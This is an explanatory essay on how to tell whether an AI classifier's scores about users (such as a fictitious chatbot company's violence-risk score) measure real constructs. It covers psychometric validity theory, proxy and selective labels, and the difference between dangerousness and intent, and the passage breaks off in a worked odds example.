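# How to tell when an AI system's inferences about people rest on invalid constructs

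## The question and the terms it needs

Courts, hospitals, schools and technology companies use statistical models to score people on qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as how likely a defendant is to reoffend, how much care a patient needs, how well a teacher teaches, or whether a chatbot user means to hurt someone. Developers build such a model from past cases, each with a recorded outcome or verdict, and adjust it until it reproduces those records well. But the records may not capture the quality the score is named after. Social scientists call the degree to which a score measures that quality its construct validity. A model can do very well on the usual tests of accuracy and still have little or no construct validity.

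A fictitious company runs a chatbot with many millions of accounts and wants to find users who may be about to attack someone. Its reviewers have read tens of thousands of accounts and given each a verdict of "violence risk" or "no violence risk". The developers train a model on these verdicts to give any account a violence-risk score between 0 and 1, and the system flags accounts whose score passes a threshold. The developers then test the model on 10,000 accounts not used in training, 200 of which the reviewers had marked as risks. Flags and verdicts match for 9,800 accounts, so the developers report that the violence-risk score is 98% accurate. Every part of this system has real counterparts.

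A model can reach 98% agreement and still be useless. A model that never flags anybody matches the reviewers on the 9,800 accounts they didn't mark and misses the 200 they did, which is 98% agreement. A model that flags 240 accounts, including 120 of the reviewers' 200, also reaches 98%, because it misses 80 and wrongly flags 120, for a total of 200 mistakes. Real categories can be even rarer. OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning, according to ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025). At that rate, a detector that never flagged anyone would be right about 99.85% of users.

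Careful developers avoid this problem by publishing more than one number. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) built detectors for eight worrying chatbot behaviours, such as claiming to have emotions, from 373,873 labels, of which only 2.7% were positive. They report that, averaged over the eight behaviours, 86% of their best detector's detections matched a human annotator's labels, and it caught 76% of the cases the annotator had marked. These figures are much more informative than accuracy, but they still only compare the detector with labels. The same is true of any figure the fictitious company could compute from its 10,000 accounts. Even if its model matched all 10,000 verdicts, the developers would know that it can predict reviewers' verdicts but not whether the reviewers can identify a violent person.

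### Construct, target and label

The vocabulary comes from measurement theory. A construct is a quality that people can't observe directly and must infer from things they can observe. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) gives socioeconomic status, teacher effectiveness and risk of recidivism (relapse into crime) as examples. The construct in the company's score is violence risk. The target is the variable that developers train a model to predict, here the verdict a reviewer would enter. Each verdict on file is a proxy label, a recorded fact that stands in for the construct. The operationalization is the rule for turning the idea of a violent user into a recorded yes or no. In practice, it consists of the reviewers' instructions, the form they fill in and the way the company settles disagreements.

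Every operationalization, even a very simple one, involves assumptions. A researcher who uses income as a measure of socioeconomic status assumes that the two are equal, or at least that one follows from the other by some formula. As Jacobs and Wallach point out, this measure understates the socioeconomic status of an artist with a large fortune and a small income.

Usually more than one rule is available, and the choice can change what the model does. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019) describes a business team that wanted to improve the "quality" of its sales leads, the prospective customers it passed on to dealers. At one point the target was whether a dealer was likely to finance the customer, and at another it was whether the customer's credit score was above or below 500. A customer could do well on one target and badly on the other. The goal of improving quality was too vague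 to determine which target to use, so the choice depended largely on the available data and on negotiations within the project.

Written instructions to annotators show the same thing. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), a paper on a safety filter for AI agents, includes a rule headed "Intent Constitutes Risk". Under this rule, any input that expresses a risky intent counts as a risk, whether or not the act is feasible or anyone carries it out. A companion rule requires annotators to base each label on specific, quotable content. Both rules are reasonable for a filter that has to stop bad requests, but together they operationalize intent as the expression of intent. As a result, annotators would count an idle boast as intent but might miss a careful plan whose neutral wording gives them nothing to quote.

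Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, put the structure into symbols. Write Y\* for the construct, Y for the proxy label and X for the information the model receives. Developers take two steps. They first adopt a measurement model, a rule F_m that turns the recorded data into a stand-in for the construct:

Ŷ\* = F_m(Y, and whatever else is on record)

Then they train a prediction model F_p to reproduce that stand-in from X:

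Ŷ = F_p(X)

A test on fresh cases can check F_p but not F_m, because no file contains Y\* to compare with. People often make the first step without noticing, because taking the label at face value assumes that Y\* = Y. Guerdan and colleagues found this assumption in five published methods for combining human and machine judgement.

Most of the error can come from the unchecked step. Suppose the reviewers' verdicts are right for 70% of a batch of accounts, and the score matches the verdicts for 98%. Because the score and the verdicts differ on only 2% of the accounts, the score is right for between 68% and 72% of them. Better engineering can close the two-point gap between the score and the verdicts, but it can't correct the 30% of verdicts that are wrong. The developers don't know how many are wrong, because their data doesn't include the verdicts' accuracy.

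Guerdan and colleagues recommend a thought experiment called the "Oracle Test", which they take from work by Chouldechova and colleagues on child welfare. An evaluator imagines a model that predicts the label perfectly and asks what worries remain. Many remain for the violence-risk score. A perfect predictor of reviewers' verdicts would flag the thriller writer whom a tired reviewer would have flagged, and miss the polite person planning violence whom the reviewer would have missed. Because these problems aren't caused by poor prediction, more data of the same kind and a larger model wouldn't fix them.

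### Three ways for a score to miss its construct

The calculation about the 70% depends on there being a fact about each account that makes the verdict right or wrong, and there may not be one.

The quality may not exist in the form the developers suppose. Violence could depend so heavily on quarrels, drink and opportunity that people have no lasting "violence risk" that shows in what they type. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, lists whether a sound theoretical foundation supports the construct as one question about validity. It remarks that practitioners are most familiar with a different question, whether the score predicts some outside criterion. Developers can easily miss an empty construct, because reviewers who have seen the same films and read the same news will share a stereotype of what a violent person sounds like. They will apply it consistently,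 and a model can learn to detect it accurately even if no such trait exists.

Even when a construct is real, people can mean different things by it. Jacobs and Wallach call a construct essentially contested when it has several understandings that depend on context and sometimes conflict; their main example is fairness. "Violence risk" might mean the chance of any assault in the next year, the chance of a killing in the next few days, or the chance that the company will later regret having done nothing. Someone who gets into drunken fights scores high on the first and low on the second. If half the reviewers have one meaning in mind and half another, the model learns a mixture that measures neither. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue for settling the meaning in a separate step before anyone writes annotation guidelines or trains a classifier. In this step, which they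 call systematization, a broad idea is narrowed to an explicit definition that specifies what to observe and why. For instance, one might measure text that demeans social groups by counting particular patterns, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease. Part of their reason is that outsiders, including the people a system will affect, can challenge a definition, but few of them can challenge a classifier.

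In the remaining case, the construct is sound and people agree on it, but the label measures something else. Many American health systems have used models to find the patients who would benefit most from extra care, assuming that these are the patients with the greatest needs. The models were built to predict the cost of care. Patients with equal needs but worse access to doctors cost less, so the models ranked them lower. In one such model, which Obermeyer and colleagues analysed and Jacobs and Wallach discuss, only 18% of the patients selected were Black, a smaller share than health disparities in the United States would suggest. Similarly, COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants, defines recidivism as a new arrest within two years. An arrest can be mistaken, many crimes lead to none, and arrest rates differ by race even for crimes that racial groups commit at nearly the same rate.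 *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) concludes that a model can look accurate at predicting re-arrest and still predict crime quite inaccurately.

The remedy depends on which of these has happened. If the label is bad, the remedy is to find a better one. Obermeyer and colleagues, for example, could look at patients' actual health and see what the cost figures did not show. If the construct is contested, the remedy is to decide what it means, which is partly a decision about values. If the construct is empty, no better label exists, and looking for one wastes effort. Standard evaluations do not distinguish these cases, and people who rely on them risk approving models that are accurate about the proxy but "invalid with respect to the intended target", in the words of *Falsifying Discriminant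 Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026).

### From a flag to a decision

The violence-risk score comes from a user-risk classifier, a model that scores messages, conversations or accounts for the risk that the user means or will do harm. The classifier is normally one part of a longer process. Software scans each message and flags harmful content. Other software checks how often flags occur across messages, how severe they are and whether they are becoming more frequent. Accounts that stand out go to a reviewer, who may be a person or another model. The reviewer reads the flagged passages with some of the surrounding text, then dismisses the case, acts on it or escalates it. The action may be a warning, a suspension, a ban or a report to the police, and some companies allow an appeal.

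Constructs enter this process at several points, often without comment. According to Microsoft's documentation of abuse monitoring for its Azure OpenAI service, the pattern-finding stage takes account of the "intentionality" of a customer's behaviour, such as repeated attempts to get round the model's safeguards. Repetition is an observable stand-in for intention. It may be a good one, but a security researcher and a curious teenager would also try repeatedly.

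The process also produces the labels, since reviewers' verdicts later become a model's training data. But reviewers read only the accounts that an earlier filter sent them. Guerdan and colleagues call the general problem selective labels: outcomes are recorded only for cases that a past decision let through. If the fictitious company's old filter searched for violent words, its 10,000 test accounts all contain violent words. A user who planned an attack without using such words is missing from both the training data and the test, so the 98% does not cover that user.

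If the company used actual violence as its label instead of reviewers' verdicts, the label would be closer to the construct, but the company's own actions would interfere with it. Suppose the company reports a man to the police, they visit him, and he attacks nobody. He will be recorded as harmless and the report as a false alarm, whether or not the visit stopped him. Guerdan and colleagues also list this problem, which they call intervention effects. Reviewers' verdicts avoid it, since a verdict on an old conversation doesn't change the conversation, but they record opinions rather than whether violence occurred.

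### Messages, acts and persons

A flag on a message can be read as a judgement of the message or of its writer. *FlexGuard* (2026) describes a moderation model that gives each message a risk score and includes a step to infer the writer's intent. In one of its examples, the user asks what they would do if they wanted to cause someone as much physical pain as possible. The reference label puts the message in the violence category at the "Extreme" tier. This is easy to defend as a judgement of the message, because the question is about torture and a chatbot shouldn't answer it in detail. But the message gives almost no evidence about the writer, who could be a novelist, a teenager showing off, or somebody with a victim in mind.

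A judgement about a user's act falls between a judgement about a message and one about the person. A reviewer can usually tell from the transcript whether a user asked for bomb-making instructions again after two refusals, or broke a particular rule. Whether the user is dangerous is a claim about character or the future, and the transcript is only one piece of evidence for it. Companies tend to ask for both judgements at once. OpenAI's reviewers decide whether flagged activity breaks the company's policies "and/or" suggests that the user may carry out violence, according to *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). A reviewer can be reliable on the policy question and only guess at the risk of violence, and recording a single verdict for each case hides that difference in reliability.

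OpenAI makes a good argument in the same document for looking beyond single messages, which is that a message may seem harmless alone while a pattern across a long conversation, or across several, suggests something worse. But even fifty violent messages from one account establish only that its owner often writes about violence. Inferring "violence risk" from them requires an assumption about what such writing indicates. Microsoft makes a similar inference in a tool for business customers, which combines flagged content with the pattern of a user's requests to assess whether that user is "potentially abusive" and produces an abuse score between 0 and 1. Microsoft sensibly advises customers to check other information to see whether users are "truly abusive" before suspending them.

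By contrast, Akpinar and colleagues score the chatbot's replies rather than the user's state of mind, because psychological harm depends on a user's circumstances, which a monitoring system cannot see. They fixed their definitions before building the detectors, and they warn against reading any single detection as evidence of harm. This approach is sensible when a developer is concerned with how its own product behaves, but a company that wants to know which of its users will attack someone cannot use it, because it has to assess the user's state.

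### Why companies want the score

Companies handle so many conversations that they have little choice but to use some form of automation. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users by October 2025. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing material among millions of messages. Scoring conversations at least lets reviewers read them in some order.

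A system can do harm both by missing someone dangerous and by flagging the wrong person. When it misses someone, people may die and the company may be sued. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* points to a series of lawsuits against OpenAI over its failure to report a school shooter. When it flags the wrong person, a stranger reads their private conversations, they may lose an account they depend on, and in the worst case the police go to their home. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI referred over 200 cases to the police or similar agencies but gave no baseline for comparison, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). Akpinar and colleagues note that heavy-handed blocking can also hide the rate of false alarms and drive users to platforms with fewer restrictions.

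Developers usually treat this as a question of where to set the threshold. A lower threshold misses fewer dangerous people but raises more false alarms, and a higher one does the reverse, provided the score rises with the danger. If the violence-risk score instead tracks lurid writing, lowering the threshold flags more people who write luridly, which adds false alarms without catching more dangerous people.

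## What the theory of construct validity asks of a classifier

Psychologists asked what a test score measures long before anyone built a classifier. Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association worked out what research a test needs before publication. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), by committee members Cronbach and Meehl, then explained the committee's main innovation, the term "construct validity". Most later work on the subject, including work on algorithms, starts from their paper.

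### When no outcome can settle the matter

The older way to check a test was to compare its scores with some outcome. This comparison measures the test's criterion validity, usually as a correlation. A correlation is 0 when two quantities have no linear relation and 1 when they rise together along a straight line. Psychologists call criterion validity predictive if the outcome comes later and concurrent if it is recorded at about the same time. An employer who tests applicants with wooden blocks cares only about whether the scores predict good work. The fictitious company's 98% also comes from a criterion check, with reviewers' verdicts as the criterion.

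A test has content validity if it covers the whole of what it is meant to measure. A spelling test has it if the words are a fair sample of those the pupils should know. To check the content validity of a violence-risk score, the company would list the ways people show violent intent (threats, fixation on one person, questions about someone's daily movements, attempts to get a weapon) and see whether its training cases include them all. Cases collected by the company's old filter for violent words would fail this check.

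Both checks assume that people already agree on what defines the quality. Cronbach and Meehl say construct validity becomes the issue when "no criterion or universe of content is accepted as entirely adequate". They imagine a researcher who wants to know whether patients who count the dots in a test figure are compulsively rigid, and who uses a psychiatrist's ratings as the criterion. One patient doesn't count dots, but the psychiatrist rates him as rigid. The psychiatrist explains that the patient seemed rather easy-going but leaned over to straighten a crooked desk blotter, and this decided the rating. Dot-counting may be as good a sign of rigidity as blotter-straightening, so the researcher has no reason to judge the test by the psychiatrist's rating.

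A reviewer's verdict is also a measurement, and it may be no better than the model's. For example, a reviewer might mark an account as a violence risk because of one bitter joke about an ex-wife. The company could check its reviewers against a forensic psychologist, but the psychologist's judgments would need checking too.

### The network of expected relations

Cronbach and Meehl propose testing many expectations at once instead of looking for a single standard. A construct gets its meaning from the laws in which it occurs, which they call its nomological network. Some of these laws connect the construct to other constructs, and at least some must connect it to things people can observe, or nobody could ever find the theory wrong.

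"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" uses as its main example a test that correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The correlation alone leaves nothing to dispute, but the claim that the test measures proneness to anxiety does. The test might instead measure academic ambition, since ambitious students might also sweat when they fail. More evidence can help decide between these explanations. Suppose the scores also correlate .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and .55 with how badly painful shocks disrupt a student's thinking, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. Of the two explanations, only anxiety would account for all these results.

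A network for violent intent might include the expectation that scores rise when a user becomes fixated on a particular person and fall when their quarrel ends. Scores should also be higher for people who later attack someone than for crime novelists, and they should stay the same when someone expresses the same plan in another dialect. These expectations are worth testing because any of them could turn out false. Writing them down also exposes disagreements about meaning. Cronbach and Meehl note that if one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" for open assault and another includes repressed hostility, the evidence that convinces the second that a test works will convince the first that it doesn't.

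The network can make a high correlation count against a test's validity. Churchgoers should score higher than other people on a test of attitudes to the church, but the two groups should overlap, since some people attend without enthusiasm. If the test separated them perfectly, it would probably just be recording attendance. Similarly, a violence-risk score that perfectly separated banned accounts from the rest would measure whether an account had been banned.

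A loose network is easy to satisfy. Cronbach and Meehl describe a scale developed on patients diagnosed with psychopathic personality. Hunters who had carelessly shot someone scored high on it, and so did professional actors, and nurses whose supervisors described them as "not shy". Cronbach and Meehl count these results in the scale's favour, because clinicians who knew the scale would have predicted them. That is fair for a research tool, but anyone who used the scale to identify dangerous people would also pick out professional actors.

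When a prediction fails, the test may not measure the construct, the theory may be wrong, or the study may have been a poor one. Test developers are tempted to blame the theory, and Cronbach and Meehl warn that "this way lies delusion" unless the developer goes on to test a better one. They are stricter with test users, who can treat the results of an unvalidated test as suggestions to confirm with other evidence, but not as grounds for a final decision. By that rule, a company with an unvalidated violence-risk score could use it to choose which accounts to read but not which to ban.

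The same paper contains the best defence of training on imperfect labels. People first judged temperature by touch, and they trusted the first thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with touch. The thermometer turned out to be the better measure: observers agreed on its readings, melting points came out nearly constant, and physicists eventually explained why it worked. A model trained on mediocre verdicts could similarly become more accurate than its reviewers. But the company could only learn this from regularities like the constant melting points, because comparing the model with the reviewers' verdicts would count its improvements as errors.

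Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice to quantify construct validity through such networks, and that the validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown.

### Two constructs, two methods

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) turns part of this programme into a table that anyone can fill in. It starts from the fact that every score reflects both a trait and the method used to measure it. In a study from 1920, ratings of teachers' intelligence correlated .63 with ratings of their voices. The two traits are probably not that closely related. It is more likely that raters who liked a teacher gave high marks for everything, so part of each rating came from the method.

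Reliability is agreement between very similar ways of measuring the same thing, such as giving the same test twice, while convergent validity is agreement between very different ways of measuring it. Two reviewers who read the same transcript are using almost the same method, so their agreement is mainly evidence of reliability. Having a second language model read that transcript adds little evidence of validity. Discriminant validity requires that a score not correlate too strongly with measures of other things.

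Suppose the fictitious company recruits 500 consenting users to study two constructs, violent intent and emotional distress. It measures each construct twice, once with a model that reads the users' chats and once with an interviewer who has not seen them, so each person has four scores. All the correlations here are invented, and those in brackets are reliabilities.

| | Model: intent | Model: distress | Interview: intent | Interview: distress |
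|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model: intent | (.90) | | | |
| Model: distress | .35 | (.88) | | |
| Interview: intent | **.60** | .20 | (.85) | |
| Interview: distress | .18 | **.55** | .30 | (.86) |

The bold figures are the validity values, each of which compares two methods of measuring one construct. Campbell and Fiske set four requirements:

1. The validity values must be clearly above zero and large enough to take seriously. Here .60 and .55 are.
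2. Each must exceed the correlations between different constructs measured by different methods, here .20 and .18.
3. Each should also exceed the correlations between different constructs measured by the same method, here .35 and .30.
4. The constructs should relate to each other in the same pattern whichever methods are used. This needs at least three constructs to be a real test, because two constructs have only one relation between them.

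Now suppose the study comes out differently:

| | Model: intent | Model: distress | Interview: intent | Interview: distress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model: intent | (.90) | | | |
| Model: distress | .80 | (.88) | | |
| Interview: intent | **.25** | .22 | (.85) | |
| Interview: distress | .45 | **.50** | .30 | (.86) |

The model's intent score is as reliable as before, and its correlation of .25 with the interviewer's judgement of intent is far too high to be due to chance in a sample of 500. A developer who looked only at that figure could report a significant correlation with expert interviews. But the intent score correlates .45 with the interviewer's judgement of distress, so it is a better measure of distress than of intent. The model's two scores also correlate .80 with each other, while the interviewer's two judgements correlate only .30. The model has probably learned to detect emotional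 language, and both scores measure it.

Part of the .25 comes from distress as well, because distressed people in this sample have somewhat more violent intent. The standard formula for removing the influence of a third variable gives what remains:

(.25 − .45 × .30) / √((1 − .45²)(1 − .30²)) ≈ .13

A correlation of .13 accounts for less than 2% of the variation between people. If the company bans users with high intent scores, it will mostly ban people who are upset.

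Real matrices often look like this one. Campbell and Fiske reprint a study of 166 people that compared peers' ratings of intelligence and effort with an objective measure of each. The objective measure of effort correlated more strongly with peers' ratings of intelligence (.46) than with their ratings of effort (.40). Across the studies they collected, the method usually contributed more to scores than the trait did. In one of the best studies, clinical psychology students rated themselves and were rated by three teammates after living together for six days. Even for the best traits, the two sets of ratings correlated only between .31 and .46. If a company's model appears to infer intent from a few chats far more accurately than that, the company should check whether its two methods are really different.

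A poor matrix doesn't show what went wrong. Perhaps neither method measures the trait, or only one does. Campbell and Fiske add that the trait may not be "a functional unity", meaning that what people call one quality is several separate tendencies that show up in different situations. Even a good matrix can distinguish a construct only from the rivals someone thought to include. The first table shows that the model's intent score isn't a distress score, but the score could still be measuring vulgarity, youth or a taste for horror fiction. The 2026 paper *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* offers a statistical test for rivals of this kind.

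### Consequences or causes

Psychologists later disagreed about what the word "valid" should cover. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick treats validity as an overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support both what people take a score to mean and what they do based on it.

Messick names two ways a score can go wrong. In construct underrepresentation, the test leaves out part of the construct, as when a violence-risk score covers threats but not quiet planning. In construct-irrelevant variance, something outside the construct affects the score, as when poor readers fail a mathematics exam because its wording is difficult. Most tests have both problems. Underrepresentation would mostly make the violence-risk score miss dangerous people, while irrelevant variance would mostly make it flag harmless ones.

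Messick treats social consequences as part of validity, but bad consequences count against a score only when they come from one of those two faults. Suppose the company bans speakers of one dialect twice as often as other users. The disparity is evidence of invalidity if the model is reacting to the dialect. But if the groups really differ in violent intent, the score may be valid, and whether to ban people because of it is a policy question. Messick also includes a construct's name among the things to examine, since names carry value judgements. A manager would probably treat an account with a high "violence risk" score differently from one with a high "angry language" score, even if the same model produced both numbers.

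Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, propose a much simpler definition, under which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. They treat everything else as either evidence about whether those two conditions hold or a separate question about whether to use the test. They conclude that researchers should study how the attribute affects the scores instead of collecting correlations with other attributes.

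For the violence-risk score to measure intent, a person's intent would have to affect what they type, and what they type would have to affect the score. Engineers can study the second effect by changing a message and watching the score. The first depends on human behaviour and is probably weaker. If someone plans an attack but tells the chatbot nothing about it, the score can't respond to their intent. And if no stable quality of "violence risk" exists, it can't affect what anyone types.

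A company could avoid the question of construct validity by defining its score as a weighted count of flagged messages. The score would then be an index, like a cost-of-living index, whose components its makers can choose by convention. But it wouldn't measure intent, so the company would have no grounds for calling it an intent score.

Borsboom and colleagues' definition is clear, but it doesn't include a procedure for finding out whether its conditions hold. In practice, much of the evidence will still be the kind that Cronbach and Meehl described. Messick's broader view gives companies a reason to look at what happens to the people they flag, but good results may then seem to compensate for a missing construct. If flagged users receive a helpline number and are glad of it, the company has learned that its helpline programme is useful, but not whether the score measures violent intent.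 It makes sense to settle Borsboom and colleagues' question first, because no study of consequences can answer it.

### Carrying the theory over to algorithms

Computer scientists came to these ideas late. Jacobs and Wallach note that measurement modelling was largely missing from their field, and they introduce it with a person's height. Each reading is the true height plus an error:

ĥₙ = h + εₙ

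If the errors are random and average zero, the mean of many readings approaches the true height. But people on dating sites overstate their height, men more than women, and averaging more profiles wouldn't remove that error. Similarly, having five reviewers read each account reduces the effect of one reviewer's carelessness, but not the effect of a stereotype that all five share.

Even a measure of something as plain as income can fail in the same way. Jacobs and Wallach cite a Human Rights Watch report on Britain's Universal Credit system, which added up a claimant's pay over a rolling month. Its designers had assumed that the total would be one month's wages, but someone who received £1,000 on 30 March and £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits.

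Coston and colleagues translate the types of validity into questions for people deciding whether to build a predictive model. They group common faults by whether the mismatch lies in the input features, the target, or the population. In New York's stop-and-frisk data, for instance, a model could have equal error rates across groups among the people police stopped but unequal rates among the city's residents. They put validity before fairness, since there is little point in equalising errors on a label that doesn't represent the construct.

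The main example is a hotline that receives reports of child abuse, where staff must decide which reports to investigate. Developers begin by writing down what they would ask an oracle who knew the future, such as whether the child will suffer harm in the next year. They then compare that question with the outcomes on file, such as a second report to the hotline or the child's removal from the home. Harm and a second report can each occur without the other, and poor families and families of colour are more likely to be reported again regardless of the true risk. Removal is a selective label, meaning that it is recorded only for investigated cases.

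Developers can check such a proxy by testing whether the score also predicts a related outcome from a different source. Developers of a screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, trained it to predict removal from the home, and found that children with high scores also had a higher risk of emergency visits or hospital stays for injury. This is better evidence than another test against removals, because an injury isn't a decision by the welfare agency. A chatbot company could, for example, test whether a model trained on reviewers' verdicts also predicts court orders for threats. Coston and colleagues present their questions as the outline of a protocol and leave the details to later work with practitioners. They deliberately ask whether a model is appropriate in the setting, because checklists of steps to complete before release tend to assume that release will follow.

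Recent work applies the theory to language models. Wallach and colleagues proposed the separate step for defining a construct in 2025, and *The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) makes a more mathematical argument against taking a convenient quantity from a model and renaming it. For example, many language models represent a text as an embedding, a long list of numbers, and researchers have used the distance between two embeddings to measure "novelty" or "creativity". Li and colleagues reviewed publications from 2021 to 2025 and found nearly identical distance measures used for different and sometimes contradictory constructs.

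They also show why a model can't isolate a construct from unlabelled text alone. Suppose two independent hidden factors, intent (c) and writing style (z), shape what people write, and both follow the standard bell curve. Define two mixtures:

c′ = (c + z) / √2  and  z′ = (z − c) / √2

Like c and z, the mixtures c′ and z′ are independent and follow the standard bell curve. A model built on them can therefore fit the text exactly as well as one built on c and z, and the text gives no reason to prefer the pair with the right meaning. The proof assumes bell curves and no labels, so it doesn't apply directly to a classifier trained on verdicts. With labels, the classifier learns whichever mixture best predicts the reviewers' verdicts, so if reviewers react to style, its "intent" will include style.

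Li and colleagues propose a protocol with three phases. Researchers first define the construct, list nuisance factors such as topic, length and dialect, and collect texts that experts agree are high, low or borderline. They then design the measure to reduce the influence of those factors. Finally, they publish a "Validity Card" with the results of tests for reliability and the various kinds of validity. In one of the proposed methods, a language model rewrites each text to remove the construct but keep the topic, and researchers subtract the rewritten text's score from the original's. This should work well for constructs such as stated opinion, which a reader can point to in the text. It is less convincing for intent, because the rewriting model would have to distinguish words that express intent from words that only sound violent, which is the same task the classifier was meant to perform.

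### Prediction without a construct

A developer may reply that a score that predicts violence is useful whatever it measures, so all this is unnecessary. The psychologist Anne Anastasi argued similarly in 1950 that claiming a test measures anything beyond its criterion is "pure speculation". Cronbach and Meehl disagreed, but they conceded that someone who wants to predict only how much students' palms will sweat needs a correlation and a description of the conditions, and no theory of anxiety.

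The objection succeeds when the predicted outcome is itself what matters. A company planning its reviewers' shifts needs only a good forecast of how many accounts they will escalate next week. An insurer setting a budget likewise needs only a good forecast of medical costs. The problem that Obermeyer and colleagues found came from using predicted cost to decide who needed care. Messick makes the same distinction with the wordy exam. Difficult wording may help the exam predict performance in a job that requires both reading and subject knowledge, but the score still isn't a measure of subject knowledge alone.

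Even using a score only for prediction depends on conditions staying the same. Cronbach and Meehl observe that a counsellor must often forecast behaviour in situations where nobody has measured how well the test predicts it, and that only a theory of what the test measures then gives any reason to expect the correlation to hold. A violence-risk score has the same problem whenever the company launches in a new country or users change how they write to the chatbot.

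The objection fails when people read the score as a fact about the person. Suppose reliable records show that 3% of high-scoring users commit an assault within a year, compared with 1% of other users. The score does predict assault, which might justify showing those users a link to a crisis line. But suppose the model bases the score entirely on signs that a user is young, male and awake at three in the morning. The company can then truthfully say that 3% of such users commit an assault, but it can't truthfully tell the police that it has found signs that a particular user intends to attack someone, because the score doesn't depend on what he intends. His score would stay the same even if he proved that his violent messages were part of a screenplay.

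## Whether dangerousness, intent and trustworthiness can be measured

Companies that assess their users mostly want to know whether someone is dangerous, what they intend, and whether to trust them. A developer who tries to say what would make "this user is dangerous" true or false soon has to add details that the sentence leaves out. Because "dangerous" looks like a plain description of a person, as "tall" is, it is easy to assume that a good enough model could detect it without those details.

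### Dangerousness

American courts in the 1970s often treated dangerousness as a yes-or-no question and expected psychiatrists to answer it that way. Steadman (2000), in *From Dangerousness to Risk Assessment of Community Violence*, describes how researchers began asking how probable violence was instead. Steadman divides dangerousness into risk factors (the facts used to predict violence), harm (the kind and amount of violence predicted) and risk level (the probability of that harm). The probability can change over time, and in Steadman's view it is "not a trait of the person". Assessors estimate it by combining facts about the person's history, condition and likely surroundings.

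Two hypothetical men show how much the details matter. One gets into bar fights at a steady rate and has a 20% chance of assaulting someone in the next year. About one in 200 of his assaults would be fatal. The other has never hit anyone but is fixated on his former wife. He has a 3% chance of attacking her this week, because of a court hearing, and about a 0.02% chance in each later week. An attack would have a 50% chance of killing her. If she moved somewhere he couldn't find, his chance of attacking her this week would fall to 0.1%.

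| What the score predicts | Bar fighter | Former husband |
|---|---|---|
| Any assault in the next year | 20% | 4% |
| Any assault in the next week | 0.4% | 3% |
| A killing in the next year | 0.1% | 2% |
| Any assault in the next week, if the former wife has moved | 0.4% | 0.1% |

The bar fighter is five times as likely as the former husband to assault someone this year, but the former husband is about seven times as likely to do so this week. Which man is more dangerous therefore depends on the period chosen, and American courts left that choice to the experts. Steadman quotes Alexander Brooks, who observed in 1978 that legislators had not adequately defined dangerousness, so each expert supplied "his own personal and subjective definition".

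One reason to believe that dangerousness is a lasting trait is that a few people commit much of the violence. *Violence Risk Assessment* (Douglas and Skeem, 2005) cites a study in which the most violent 5% of psychiatric patients accounted for 45% of violent incidents. But those patients may have spent the whole period in the most violent surroundings. Chance also contributes, because any group that researchers pick afterwards for having the most incidents will have more than its share.

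Douglas and Skeem distinguish a person's risk status, their risk of violence compared with other people's, from their risk state, how likely they are to become violent at a given time. Status depends mostly on facts that treatment can't change, such as past violence. State also depends on things that can change gradually, such as hostility, or within hours, such as drug use. A company that flags an account in March because of its owner's state and bans him in June has treated his state as his status. Douglas and Skeem advise assessors to repeat their assessments about as often as the important factors change, but in 2005 they found hardly any systematic data on how quickly those factors change.

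They also warn that a factor can predict violence without causing it. A man's drinking may make him violent by weakening his self-control, or it may only be a sign that he spends his evenings with violent friends. If the friends are the cause, he could stop drinking and be as dangerous as before, but a score that counted his drinks would fall. According to Steadman, some clinical researchers allow for changing circumstances by giving conditional assessments, with one probability if the patient stays sober and another if he doesn't. A chatbot company could give these too, but it would rarely find out which condition held.

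Developers can test a forecast, at least for groups, once they specify the harm, the period and the conditions. If a model's forecasts are accurate, about 3% of the people it gives a 3% chance of committing an assault will commit one. Follow-up studies can measure how accurate such forecasts are, but they can't determine how high the probability must be before a person counts as dangerous. An American Psychiatric Association task force concluded in 1974 that dangerousness was not a medical diagnosis and that it involved legal judgement and social policy.

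### Intent

Criminal lawyers divide what other people call intent into several grades. The Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal law that the American Law Institute published in 1962, has four. For example, a carer injects an old man with insulin he doesn't need, and he dies. She acts purposely if she wants him dead. She acts knowingly if she only wants him unconscious while she robs the house, but is practically certain the dose will kill him. She acts recklessly if she realises it might kill him and injects him anyway. She acts negligently if the danger never occurs to her but should have.

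Suppose a chatbot user asks how much insulin would kill an adult. The user could be a novelist working out a plot, a nurse who wants to avoid a fatal mistake, or someone planning a murder, and the question alone doesn't show why they want the figure. None of the four grades applies yet, because each describes a person's state of mind about an act or its result, and nobody has been hurt and perhaps nobody will be.

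The same question can be strong evidence at a trial and weak evidence for a company. Suppose, to choose round numbers, that a person planning to poison someone is 1,000 times as likely to ask it as a person who isn't. The effect of the question on the odds is then:

odds after the question = odds before it × 1,000

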